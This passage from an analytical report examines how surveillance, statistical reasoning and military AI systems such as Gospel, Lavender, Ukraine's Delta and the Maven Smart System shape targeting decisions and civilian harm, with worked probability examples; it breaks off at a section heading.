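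Now suppose that in 40% of innocent cases the analysts have made a mistake at the start, such as linking the car to the wrong house, and that this makes everything the driver does look suspicious. In the other 60%, each action has an independent one-in-six chance of looking suspicious. A single action still looks suspicious half the time:

0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5

But the chance that all ten look suspicious is now far higher than it would be if they were independent:

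0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.4

Ten suspicious actions therefore multiply the odds by only 1/0.4, or 2.5.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% |
| One suspicious action | 2 | 2% |
| Ten suspicious actions, with a possible shared error | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| One suspicious action and one equally good report from an independent source | 4 | 4% |
| Ten independent suspicious actions | 1,024 | 91% |

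An analyst who overlooks the shared error will be 91% sure when the correct probability is 2.5%. Another eight hours of the same video can't raise the multiplier above 2.5, because the video doesn't show whether the house was the right one. A single independent report adds more evidence than nine further actions seen on the same screen. Real observations rarely depend on each other this much, but the Kabul analysts' readings of the package, the route and the gate all depended on the link between the car and the compound.

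Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* reports that Said recommended putting someone in the strike team to argue for innocent explanations. That could make analysts interpret the video less selectively. But a sceptic watching the same video can only say that the package might be harmless, while someone who knew the neighbourhood could have said whose house it was.

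### Strikes that surveillance prevents

Military officers argue that watching for longer makes strikes safer. The commander of a Predator wing boasted that his crews "own time" and could make sure they had the right target. McKenzie said the Kabul strike was not rushed, but that the threat had left no time to study the "pattern of life", the daily routine of the people at a location. He expected later strikes in Afghanistan to allow time for this. Said's recommendations were also limited to urgent, defensive strikes in cities.

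The argument for more surveillance is strongest where the target is real and the danger is to people nearby. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, examined military reviews of strikes in Iraq and Syria and visited nearly 100 of the sites. Some teams checked for civilians using as little as 11 seconds of video, often because drones were scarce. In more than half of the cases the military accepted as credible, one or two civilians entered the area after the weapon was fired, and a wider camera view or another drone might have saved many of them. Pilots could also abort an attack if they saw a civilian approaching.

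Extra preparation seems to help less when the target is wrong. At the sites Khan visited, misidentification was as common in strikes planned far in advance as in urgent ones.

There seems to be no public count of strikes that commanders called off because of what a drone showed. Uruzgan is a partial example, because the strike was at first delayed. At about 5:30 a.m. the gunship was running short of fuel and ready to fire on the convoy, but the ground commander thought the vehicles were still too far away and kept watching. If he had learned over the next three hours that the people in them were civilians, hardly anyone outside the military would have heard of the convoy.

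Investigators and reporters study strikes that went wrong, including these two and the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Such cases can show how errors happen but not how often, and many failures go unreported. Misidentification appeared in 4% of the military's case records but was a major factor in 17% of the incidents Khan examined on the ground. In the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar, the military estimated that a 2016 strike had killed 7 to 24 civilians among a larger number of fighters. Khan found that it had killed more than 120 villagers, and residents said there had been no fighters near the houses. The residents had seen drones overhead for weeks and were reassured, believing the Americans knew they were there.

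## Israel before and after 7 October 2023: border surveillance, Gospel and Lavender

In 2023 Israeli intelligence explained away preparations for an attack by Hamas, the armed Islamist group that ruled Gaza. This was the opposite of the mistake in Uruzgan and Kabul, where observers took harmless behaviour for preparations to attack. On 7 October Hamas-led fighters broke through a heavily monitored border, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. In the war that followed, the Israeli military used two programs to find targets faster. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures to bomb, and Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

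### The border and the plan to cross it

Before 7 October 2023, Israel had built an underground barrier against tunnels and a new fence above it, and put cameras and automated weapons along the border. It also collected data from drones, seismic monitors and intercepted calls. In Dwoskin's (2024) Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, an American policy researcher whom Israeli intelligence briefed in 2021 said officers believed they had "a very good picture of what was happening inside" Gaza. Officers also expected the barrier to stop any attack across the border, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army report reveals years of misreading Hamas*.

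Hamas planned its attack around this equipment. According to The Conversation, the plan, which Israeli officers code-named Jericho Wall, called for a rocket barrage, drones to knock out the cameras and automated weapons, and gunmen crossing on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. The cameras could show fighters nearing the fence, but earlier warning required knowing what Hamas intended.

Israel had known the outline of Hamas's attack plan since 2018 and obtained a detailed version in May 2022. ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that most senior officers thought the plan described the forces Hamas wanted to build rather than an attack it was about to launch. Southern Command, which covers the Gaza border, had prepared for several dozen attackers at six to eight points, a far smaller assault than the plan described. The military's operations staff discussed the plan only twice in 2022. Some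 officers who reviewed it later did not know that its core dated from 2018. Herzi Halevi, who was chief of staff when Hamas attacked, said he first heard of the plan after the war began.

A few junior analysts took the plan seriously. In July 2023 one of them, in the signals intelligence agency Unit 8200, saw Hamas training that matched it. Shortly before the attack, a sergeant identified as "V" emailed senior intelligence officers that the plan was "no longer a plan only on paper", according to IDA, an American research organisation.

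### Why the warnings changed so little

Senior Israeli officers believed that Hamas cared more about governing Gaza than about fighting Israel, and that the 11-day war in May 2021 had deterred it. Hamas used deception to encourage this belief, according to the military's summary of its inquiry (NPR, *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack*, 2025).

The belief also influenced what intelligence Israel collected. Most resources went to tracking Hamas's rockets. About a year before the attack, military intelligence recommended that its units stop following Hamas members below the rank of brigade commander, partly because the barrier seemed to make a large ground assault unlikely. Arab 48's *سياسة النيران الإسرائيلية في حرب غزة* (2026) gives this account, drawing on interviews in the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*. Units that stopped following lower-ranking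 members were less likely to find evidence against the belief.

In the weeks before the attack, the military set up red teams to reconsider whether Hamas was deterred. Red teams are groups whose job is to challenge the accepted view, much like the sceptic that the American inspector general recommended after the Kabul strike. At the end of September, the teams largely agreed with the accepted view that Hamas's leader did not want a wider conflict.

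On the night of 6 October, intelligence officers received five warning signs, including suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket units and dozens of newly activated SIM cards, according to ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. The officers found an innocent explanation for each, usually that something similar had happened before. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, discounted 45 SIM cards because a similar number had come into use a year earlier, Michigan Public (2025) reported. A false alarm is a good reason to give a signal less weight, unless the earlier alarm was a rehearsal or an attack that Hamas called off. Investigators later concluded that Hamas had come close to carrying out the plan at least twice, in spring 2022 and spring 2023.

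At 3:03 a.m. the Shin Bet warned other agencies that the signs could point to an attack. Commanders did not alert the troops on the border, partly because they feared revealing how Israel had detected the activity. Several senior officers had only part of the information, and nobody briefed the head of the air force. The military's investigators thought a single authority with all the information would probably have issued an alert.

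In November 2025 an expert panel that had reviewed the military's inquiries concluded that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence, Israel National News reported. That conclusion holds better for the attack plan than for the movements of the people who carried it out. Unit 8200 was not tracking the hundreds of devices that Hamas members switched on the night before the attack, so it could not see them gathering.

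Some officers also blame too much faith in technology. Two former senior commanders told the Post that Unit 8200's focus on AI was a significant reason the attack came as a surprise. The unit had cut Arabic specialists, and an analyst who had exposed Hamas's plan could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* reports that in July 2026 Roni Numa, the retired general investigating how the military handled Jericho Wall, was shocked that "very serious people" had expected speech-to-text software to replace listeners who understood Arabic and the culture.

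These changes may have made it harder for analysts to be heard, but they do not explain why officers discounted a detailed plan they had read. Numa himself said that the military had failed to understand Hamas's plans for nearly a decade, longer than Unit 8200's reorganisation lasted. His mandate does not cover politicians, and Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, reported that Israel still had no state commission of inquiry in October 2026.

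### How Gospel and Lavender work

When Israel began bombing Gaza, it drew on a "target bank", a list of locations that analysts had built up over years. They had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. The Post reports that when the bank ran low, the military used Gospel to refill it. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the system produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these figures measure how fast the military produced targets, not how many it attacked.

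Gospel combines the results of hundreds of smaller algorithms, which search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media. One searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. A former officer said such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. Gospel produces a list of coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other targets. An analyst checks each target, and if it passes, a senior officer adds it to the target bank. According to press reports cited by Human Rights Watch (2024), the targets also include the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian buildings that the military attacks to shock residents into putting pressure on Hamas.

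Lavender gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and officers choose the score above which someone becomes a possible target (Woodcock and Rehak, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, 2026). Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses can raise a person's score.

Human Rights Watch thinks Lavender probably uses positive-unlabelled learning. The program starts with people the military already suspects of being militants and looks for others who resemble them. Nobody has confirmed that everyone else is a civilian, so it is hard to measure how often the program flags civilians by mistake. The war also changed what the data meant. In October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, and after that a new address often meant only that someone had fled.

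The Israeli military describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence about members of armed groups, and says that being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target.

### How long officers spent on each name

In April 2024 +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* reported what six Israeli intelligence officers had said about the first weeks of the war. Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers knew that it made errors in about 10% of cases, but one said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to make sure that it was a man. On these figures:

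37,000 × 10% = 3,700 people wrongly flagged

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours

There is no public record of how many of the flagged people Israel attacked, so the 3,700 figure is not a count of deaths. The 10% figure comes from an internal check that no outsider has audited.

The Post's sources gave longer times, from three minutes to five hours. They described a target centre with about 300 soldiers working around the clock. If all 300 had shared the 37,000 names equally, the work would have taken each of them:

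| Time per name | Total hours | Work for each of 300 soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | about 6 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | about 51 twelve-hour shifts |

The military could not have given every name a five-hour review in the first weeks, but it had enough staff to spend much more than 20 seconds on each, so the short reviews were at least partly a choice.

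The Post puts more emphasis on the rules that commanders set. Before the war, soldiers needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and commanders reduced this to one when the war began. In some cases poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration, and at times the only requirement was that the target was male. Kahn and colleagues cite the Post when they call the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". The Post's article does not make that claim, and its account of strikes with almost no checking resembles +972's.

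Senior commanders could not easily make up for weak checking at lower levels. The reports they received did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a person, so they could not adjust their trust to the source. An internal audit had already found that some of the software for processing Arabic misinterpreted important slang.

The military rejected this account again on 1 October 2026, in a statement published in ynet's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. It said AI had never independently selected targets, that authorised intelligence officers identified them, and that operational commanders decided whether to strike. An Israeli military source quoted in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* said each proposal also went through planning and legal review, which intelligence staff do not see. The two sides may disagree less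 than they seem to, because an officer who spends only 20 seconds approving a target can still comply with a rule requiring human approval.

### When fighters are rare

In the earlier example of 100 buildings, one in five was military. Fighters are usually a much smaller share of a population, so even a far more accurate test can flag many of the wrong people. In an invented population of one million, suppose that 3% are fighters, and that a test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

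30,000 × 90% = 27,000 fighters flagged

970,000 × 1% = 9,700 others flagged

9,700 / (27,000 + 9,700) ≈ 26%

Roughly one in four of the people the test flags are not fighters, even though it clears 99% of non-fighters. To cut that share to one in ten while still catching 90% of the fighters, the test could flag no more than about 0.3% of non-fighters.

Officers can lengthen the list by lowering the threshold. If a lower threshold flags 95% of the fighters and 3% of the others, the list gains 1,500 fighters and 19,400 other people, and more than half of the people on it are now not fighters.

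Corroboration has the opposite effect. Suppose an independent source confirms 90% of the fighters on the original list and wrongly confirms 10% of the others. Suppose also that all the fighters are men and half of the people wrongly flagged are women.

| Check on the original list | Fighters remaining | Others remaining | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
| Target is male | 27,000 | 4,850 | 15% |
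| One independent source | 24,300 | 970 | 4% |
| Two independent sources | 21,870 | 97 | 0.4% |

In this example, using one source instead of two makes the share of errors about nine times larger, and replacing the remaining source with a check of the target's sex raises it to 15%. The real figures would depend on how good the sources were and how independent they were of Lavender's data.

### Three causes of civilian deaths

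Misidentifying a person is only one way in which a strike kills civilians. Commanders may also knowingly accept the deaths of people near a real target, and they may order more strikes. Let N be the number of strikes, b the average number of bystanders each one kills, and e the share of strikes aimed at someone wrongly identified as a fighter. If every strike kills its target, then:

civilian deaths = N × (b + e)

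With 1,000 strikes, two bystanders killed in each and a 10% error rate, 2,100 civilians and 900 fighters die.

| Change | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 2,100 |
| Cancel all 100 strikes on wrongly identified people | 1,800 |
| Halve the bystanders killed per strike | 1,100 |
| Halve the number of strikes | 1,050 |

These numbers are invented, but they give 2.3 civilian deaths for each fighter. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* reports that senior Israeli officers estimate two to three for the war. If the reported error rate is roughly right, a Lavender that made no errors would have prevented only a modest share of the deaths from strikes like these.

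The clearest public evidence is about the civilian deaths that commanders accepted. An order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers approve attacks on low-ranking fighters that risked killing up to 20 civilians, according to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), which draws on a *New York Times* investigation. A former legal adviser to the military told the Post that in 2014 the acceptable figure was one civilian for a high-level militant.

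The military acknowledges the thresholds but says that they determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that he still had to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage. JINSA's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting* likewise argues that a threshold is not a quota. In The Times of Israel's *The airstrikes we canceled*, a reservist who requested strikes describes how high estimates of harm led planners to choose smaller bombs or call off attacks. It would therefore be wrong to assume that every strike killed 20 people, but raising the threshold still let less senior officers approve strikes that had previously needed higher approval.

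This cause can operate without misidentification, as an attack on the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023 shows. The target, Ibrahim Biari, was a real Hamas commander, so a more accurate way of identifying Hamas members would have made no difference. Intelligence staff knew that he was in a tunnel but not which building he was under, so the military destroyed several buildings with people still inside. Former soldiers told *Haaretz*, in a report summarised by Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, that the military had expected to kill or injure about 100 people. Hamas put the number of dead and wounded at 400.

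The estimates of civilian harm could also be wrong. One soldier told the Post that his unit estimated the occupancy of a district's buildings by counting phones near a cell tower and dividing by the usual population. If the result was 25% or less, a green light came on and the proposal could go to a commander. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was dead. If half the phones were dead, a district where 40% of the people remained would have appeared to have only 20%. A district average also cannot show which buildings the remaining families are in.

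The number of targets is well documented because the military publicised it. By 2 November 2023, it said that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, or more than 400 a day. During the 11-day war in 2021, it had used data science to hit 450 in total. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, considers this increase a more serious danger than officers trusting machines too much. The law of war permits but does not require armies to attack lawful targets, and in the past the difficulty of finding targets often limited their attacks. Software can remove that limit without anyone breaking the law. His concern extends beyond Gaza, since press reports describe such systems as central to the American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026.

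Shereshevsky leaves open whether Israel would have bombed much less without the software, and its leaders seem to have wanted more targets in any case. *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını*, the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber's summary of later +972 reporting, describes a cabinet meeting 48 hours into the bombing. Halevi reported 1,500 targets hit, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. People also added weak targets by hand. Intelligence staff had stopped following ordinary Hamas members before the war and had to start almost from nothing. One of them told *Haaretz* that reservists with no intelligence experience listed anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook.

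Evidence about misidentification is the weakest. The documentary *NAZA*, which won a prize at the Venice film festival in September 2026, interviews 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and takes its name from a Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. One interviewee says that Lavender's error rate was 15% and that it linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. These figures are consistent with a lower threshold, which would produce a longer list with more errors, but one person can have several phones, and the film gives no second source for the figures. The Times of Israel found that the film's subtitles make some statements sound more definite than they were in Hebrew. Other witnesses may be reluctant to speak because Netanyahu called in October for the participants to be identified and prosecuted.

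To measure misidentification, investigators would need to know who proposed each target, what evidence the officer saw and who died. The public usually learns only who died. On 10 October 2023 a strike on a house in Deir al-Balah killed 21 members of the al-Najjar family and three neighbours. Amnesty International identified an American-made bomb guidance kit in the rubble and found no sign of a military target. It could not establish whether software had proposed the house, whether an analyst had made a mistake, or whether a commander had approved the deaths in order to kill someone he believed was there.

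## Ukraine's Delta system and decisions about where to place forces

Israel used Gospel and Lavender to find targets. Ukraine also uses software to decide where to put its guns, drones and soldiers. Its main system, Delta, is a digital map of the war that troops open in a web browser or on a phone. Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that flew reconnaissance drones, started it after fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine in 2014. Delta had about 50 registered users when Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022 and now has more than 200,000, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war*.

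### One map from many reports

Drone crews mark what they find on Delta's map, operators add objects from radars and other sensors, and analysts add what they see in satellite images. Civilians can send in sightings through chatbots, and staff check these before adding them. The Washington research organisation CSIS's paper *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* puts the total at more than 600,000 enemy objects a month. Ukrainska Pravda (2024) describes layers that users can switch on and off, showing trenches, anti-tank obstacles, observation posts, jammers, recent sightings of vehicles, and Ukrainian drones in the air. Each object shows who reported it, so users can ask that person for details.

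Two narrower programs, Kropyva and GIS Arta, support the artillery. With Kropyva, a soldier marks an enemy position on a tablet, and the app sends it to nearby guns and helps them fire together, as Cooper explains in *….and now something entirely different…*. GIS Arta passes each request for fire to the nearest available weapon. Delta and Kropyva exchange data, but according to CSIS they are not fully integrated.

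A battery commander looking for a firing position can use such maps to check which targets are in range, whether a known Russian observation post overlooks the spot, and which road leads out. New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia* reports that GIS Arta lets batteries set up, fire and leave within minutes rather than hours, which gives Russian guns less chance to fire back. A drone crew can plan a route around jammers, and a commander preparing a defence can see which ground the neighbouring unit already watches. Ukrainian soldiers told *Le Monde* that the shared picture had closed gaps that Russian troops had exploited to break through, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's summary of the investigation.

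Users can also work out where an enemy will be next. In spring 2024 a Russian Tyulpan, a heavy self-propelled mortar, was causing losses in one sector, and drone crews who spotted it kept arriving too late. Artem Bielienkov, the chief of staff of a drone unit, told Ukrainska Pravda that his team combined their own sightings with their neighbours' and with radar records of the mortar's fire to estimate its hiding place and its main and reserve firing positions. They waited over those places for several nights. Twice a drone reached a position after the mortar had left, but on the third attempt it destroyed the mortar.

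### From a drone's camera to the first shells

Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, by James Andreasen, an American Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the mission that supports Ukraine, describes how Delta handles a typical sighting. A drone crew's video goes into Vezha, the part of Delta that handles live footage. A computer-vision program called Avengers flags a probable vehicle. Ukraine's defence ministry says this takes about 2.2 seconds. A person checks the image and labels it only as precisely as the evidence allows, for example as "howitzer", "car" or "unknown". The label then appears on the map with coordinates, a time, a picture and the user's handle. The commander responsible for that area usually already has authority to fire, so he can choose a weapon without asking a distant headquarters.

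In *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a *New York Times* report from the eastern front, a battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova (2026) that if he chooses artillery, the first shells now come three to five minutes after a unit's report. He said it once took at least 20 minutes.

Other published times are hard to compare with this one because they measure different things, and none of them measures how often shells hit the right target. *UKRAINE CONFLICT*, a magazine article, says that GIS Arta reportedly cut some responses to fire requests from 20 minutes to under one. According to Euromaidan Press' *NATO calls new software developed by Ukrainian Army an “Artillery Uber”*, a NATO official said that Ukrainians could prepare a German-made howitzer to fire in 50 seconds, while German and Dutch forces took 20 minutes. Ukrainska Pravda's *New radars, artillery and rocket systems in development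 in Ukraine* (2025) reports that Ukraine's artillery branch wants to get from detection to strike in two minutes with a new version of Kropyva.

### Evidence that the shared picture helped

The best example of a better decision about where to send troops comes from the defence of Kyiv in 2022. Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of Aerorozvidka, told Méheut and Konovalova that he used Delta to turn a large volume of reports, including tips from residents who saw tanks pass their houses, into a current map of the Russian advance. Within days Ukrainian troops were attacking the advance's weaker points. Honchar helped create Delta, and the Russian columns also had other problems, such as poor supply, so his account can't establish how much the map contributed.

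In a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, Ukrainian drone units using Delta "decimated" allied formations in simulated attacks, Méheut and Konovalova report. One Ukrainian officer remembered vehicles appearing constantly on his screen. Andreasen writes that in another exercise, at an American training centre in Germany, a Ukrainian group about the size of a platoon (normally a few dozen soldiers) stopped an armoured brigade (normally several thousand). American crews often saw parts of what was happening, but the information moved through their formation too slowly for anyone to use it.

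Neither account gives the rules or the scores. The Ukrainians also brought years of combat experience, specialised jamming teams and commanders with authority to act at once, and Andreasen himself calls the lesson organisational. To measure what the software added, the organisers would have needed to run the same crews with and without it. In two NATO exercises in 2024, which tested more basic functions, Delta exchanged data with allied systems and coordinated more than 50 unmanned craft.

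### Wrong entries and missing ones

Delta's early map had so many unverified reports that commanders could not tell which vehicles were real, according to TechRadar. Showing the source of each entry makes such errors easier to catch, but old sightings can still mislead, and Andreasen wants units to train with outdated tracks, duplicates and decoys. Soldiers also have to share what they know. An intelligence officer told Ukrainska Pravda in 2024 that brigades arriving in a new sector sometimes got no detailed information from the unit they replaced, and relied on a public website that showed the previous day's front line, even though the details they needed were in Delta.

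False reporting seems to have been a worse problem among Russian commanders. Digi24's *Victorii-fantomă* describes a leaked Russian defence ministry map, dated April 2026, that showed about a dozen Ukrainian settlements as captured. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought the map might be authentic but found no evidence for those gains. Russian military bloggers complained that such false reports led to needless attacks on places that headquarters had already marked as taken.

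Jamming mostly makes it harder for troops to act on what Delta's map shows. It brings down at least half of Ukraine's small attack drones before they reach their targets, according to a *Forbes* report that Euromaidan Press (2025) summarised. Delta runs on servers abroad, which protects it from Russian missiles but leaves troops dependent on an internet connection, usually through Starlink satellites.

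### How often automatic recognition fails

According to Digital State, a Ukrainian government website, Avengers recognises 70% of the enemy vehicles and equipment in video, a figure that does not account for false alarms. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an officer in Ukraine's drone forces says that drones with AI regularly failed in battlefield tests to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot. The software "still misses quite a lot", even though developers had trained it on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. A drone programmer with the National Guard explains that reliability drops quickly when a target covers only a few pixels.

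A German developer who works with Ukraine told the same outlet that his model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. That figure is the model's confidence score for a label, which may differ from how often its labels are correct.

In 2026 Russian forces painted supply trucks with zebra stripes and swirls to make them harder for software to recognise. Todd Humphreys, an AI specialist at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that a person can easily see through the disguise, but developers would have to retrain the software on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, after which Russia could change the pattern. CSIS reports that Avengers can tell decoys from real targets, but a model that recognises existing decoys may fail with new ones.

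These errors are the main practical reason Ukrainians give for leaving the choice of target to a person. GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* quotes an analyst who had spoken to several branches of the military and said that mistakes and false positives were "way too high" to do otherwise. Some soldiers also fear that drones will attack their own side. Delta's video display puts an orange frame around anything it cannot clearly identify as Russian or Ukrainian, whereas the crew of the Vincennes saw the tag "F-14" with no such warning.

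Software has a larger role once a person has chosen the target. Many drones can lock on to it and fly the last few hundred metres without a pilot, so jamming at that stage is useless. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes such equipment, told the Kyiv Independent that early results from one brigade showed the hit rate rising from 20% to 80%. Andreasen found that experienced pilots often prefer to steer by hand because they hit more often that way, and that they use the lock when the signal starts to fail.

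### Why the 2023 counteroffensive stalled

Ukraine attacked in the Zaporizhzhia region in June 2023, hoping to reach the Sea of Azov and cut Russia's land route to Crimea. Its commanders knew where the main Russian trenches and obstacles were, since even commercial satellites had photographed them for months. After five months the army had advanced about 17 kilometres. In an interview *The Economist* published that November, General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the army's commander, said each side could see everything the other was doing.

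An attacker suffers more from this than a defender, because a breakthrough requires many vehicles in one place and a large group is hard to hide. Suppose that observers or software have a 70% chance of noticing any one vehicle. A single vehicle then escapes notice 30% of the time. If the chances are independent, the probability that a column of ten escapes entirely is:

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

That is about six in a million. Shared camouflage or fog would raise the figure, but a defender doesn't have to recognise every tank to know that an attack is coming. The defender can then send drones, helicopters and artillery to the spot while the attackers are still clearing mines. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, reported that Russian minefields had grown from about 120 metres deep to as much as 500 metres.

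A more accurate map of a minefield helps an attacker choose where to cross, but he still needs equipment to clear the mines. Zaluzhnyi listed air superiority, mine-clearing equipment, trained reserves and electronic warfare among the things Ukraine lacked. In September 2022, Ukraine had found a thinly held part of the Russian line near Kharkiv and retaken thousands of square kilometres. By the following summer, the Russian line in Zaporizhzhia had no comparable weak point that a better map could have shown.

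### How Ukraine surprised Russia in Kursk

On 6 August 2024 Ukrainian brigades crossed into Russia's Kursk region, and within a week their commander said they held about 1,000 square kilometres. They had gathered in the neighbouring Sumy region, within reach of Russian drones. Russian observers could count their vehicles there, but a force in Sumy could plausibly have been preparing to defend the region. Ukraine told neither its allies nor most of its own soldiers about the plan until shortly before the attack, if at all.

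In captured documents reported by *The Guardian*, some Russian officers warned of a thrust across the border as early as January 2024 and, in June, named the town of Sudzha, which Ukraine later took. They also described border units as under strength and poorly trained. As with Israel and Jericho Wall, commanders had a good warning but did not put enough troops in the threatened area.

Ukraine gained territory through surprise, but that did not settle whether the attack was wise. Ukrainian leaders hoped to draw Russian forces away from the eastern Donetsk region, but Russia kept advancing there. Russian drones later attacked the main supply road to Sudzha. Shortly before Ukraine lost the town in March 2025, Russian soldiers crawled for kilometres through a disused gas pipeline to reach Ukrainian positions, and no drone could see them until they emerged.

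Russia is also getting better at finding and hitting targets. It began using AI guidance in more of its drones in 2026, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), and its Rubicon drone units prioritize killing Ukrainian drone operators. A crew choosing a position for its view of the enemy therefore also has to consider how exposed it will be there.

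### The argument for looking beyond targeting

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) argue in *Beyond Targeting* that armed forces have used AI mostly to find and strike targets, and have neglected other command decisions that could benefit as much. The two Georgetown University researchers start from the Maven Smart System, which they say let 20 people do targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. They look for similar gains in supplying artillery with ammunition and planning air operations.

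Guns that fire faster run out of shells sooner. To resupply them, staff must forecast demand, find out what each unit has left, order more, and choose trucks and safe routes. They do much of this by email, chat and spreadsheet, using unit reports reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose software that keeps a draft order and delivery plan up to date for a commander to approve. Ukraine has begun something similar. Delta's new Order Desk, still a pilot, handled more than 10,000 deliveries weighing almost 500 tonnes in six weeks, according to UA.News' *W systemie bojowym DELTA uruchomiono funkcję śledzenia dostaw sprzętu na pozycje*. These figures show that soldiers use it, but they don't measure whether supplies arrive sooner.

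Their more ambitious proposal concerns the American air tasking cycle, a 72-hour planning process whose timeline dates from the Vietnam War:

| Work | Hours before the day's flights begin | Proposed role for software |
|---|---|---|
| Set objectives | 72 to 60 | Outside the study |
| Develop and rank targets | 60 to 36 | Keep one current list for every headquarters |
| Choose weapons and assign aircraft | 48 to 18 | Gather the facts for planners, then draft the schedule |
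| Write and send orders | 18 to 12 | Produce the documents for approval |

Adding a target late can force planners to move aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers throughout the schedule. One of the two researchers watched General Tommy Franks grow frustrated with the resulting delays during the invasion of Iraq. They think software like that used by parcel companies could cut scheduling from 12–18 hours to a few, including human review. A single list would also make it less likely that someone bombs a site because an old spreadsheet doesn't show that it was moved to the no-strike list. The researchers expect planning to need fewer staff, and suggest that, at least in ammunition planning, officers could use the time saved to compare more options.

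The researchers concede that the same software could weaken officers' critical thinking, encourage automation bias and lead people to skip checks because they assume the computer has done them. Leaders might cut too many staff and shorten deadlines too much, leaving a headquarters unable to cope when the system fails. Programs can also report wrong answers with high confidence. The researchers would limit language models to narrow tasks, train and certify users, and leave experienced planners to match weapons to targets.

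Missing data may be the larger obstacle. A program could assign two jets to carry a missile that the available pilots are not qualified to fire, because only their squadron keeps a record of their qualifications. The proposed systems do not exist yet, so their benefits are forecasts based on Maven and on companies whose vans do not come under attack.

Air tasking is also still largely a way to bomb targets. If software shortens it, commanders could use the time saved to check targets more carefully or, as Shereshevsky fears, to strike more of them. The study leaves the setting of objectives to a later paper, so it does not cover decisions like Ukaine's to send scarce brigades into Kursk while Russia was advancing in Donetsk.

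## The Maven Smart System: how machine analysis becomes a list of targets

The Maven Smart System, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco took as their model, is the American military's main software for finding targets and organising attacks on them. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Between those dates the United States went to war with Iran and struck 13,000 targets in 38 days with Maven's help. The Pentagon publicises such figures but has published much less about how often the targets were the right ones.

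Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to search drone video automatically. In *Written Statement for the Record*, his testimony to Congress, Stanley (2026) says analysts were then watching the video for sixteen hours a day. He explains in Pirate Wires' *how the military is using palantir* that the first models could pick out cars and people, but this helped little because units still shared information by whiteboard, slide, paper and email. Google, an early partner, left after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over and built the Smart System, a shared map that combines the models' results with other intelligence.

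In 2011, Palantir's software combined records from Afghanistan and showed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times, Lawfare reports in a review of *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps later developed the Maven Smart System through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in 2020, according to the Department of War. The first test went badly, but by 2022 the corps relied on Maven for targeting. A 2024 contract extended it to thousands of users at five of the military's top-level commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*), and all of these commands now have it.

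### From a satellite image to a strike

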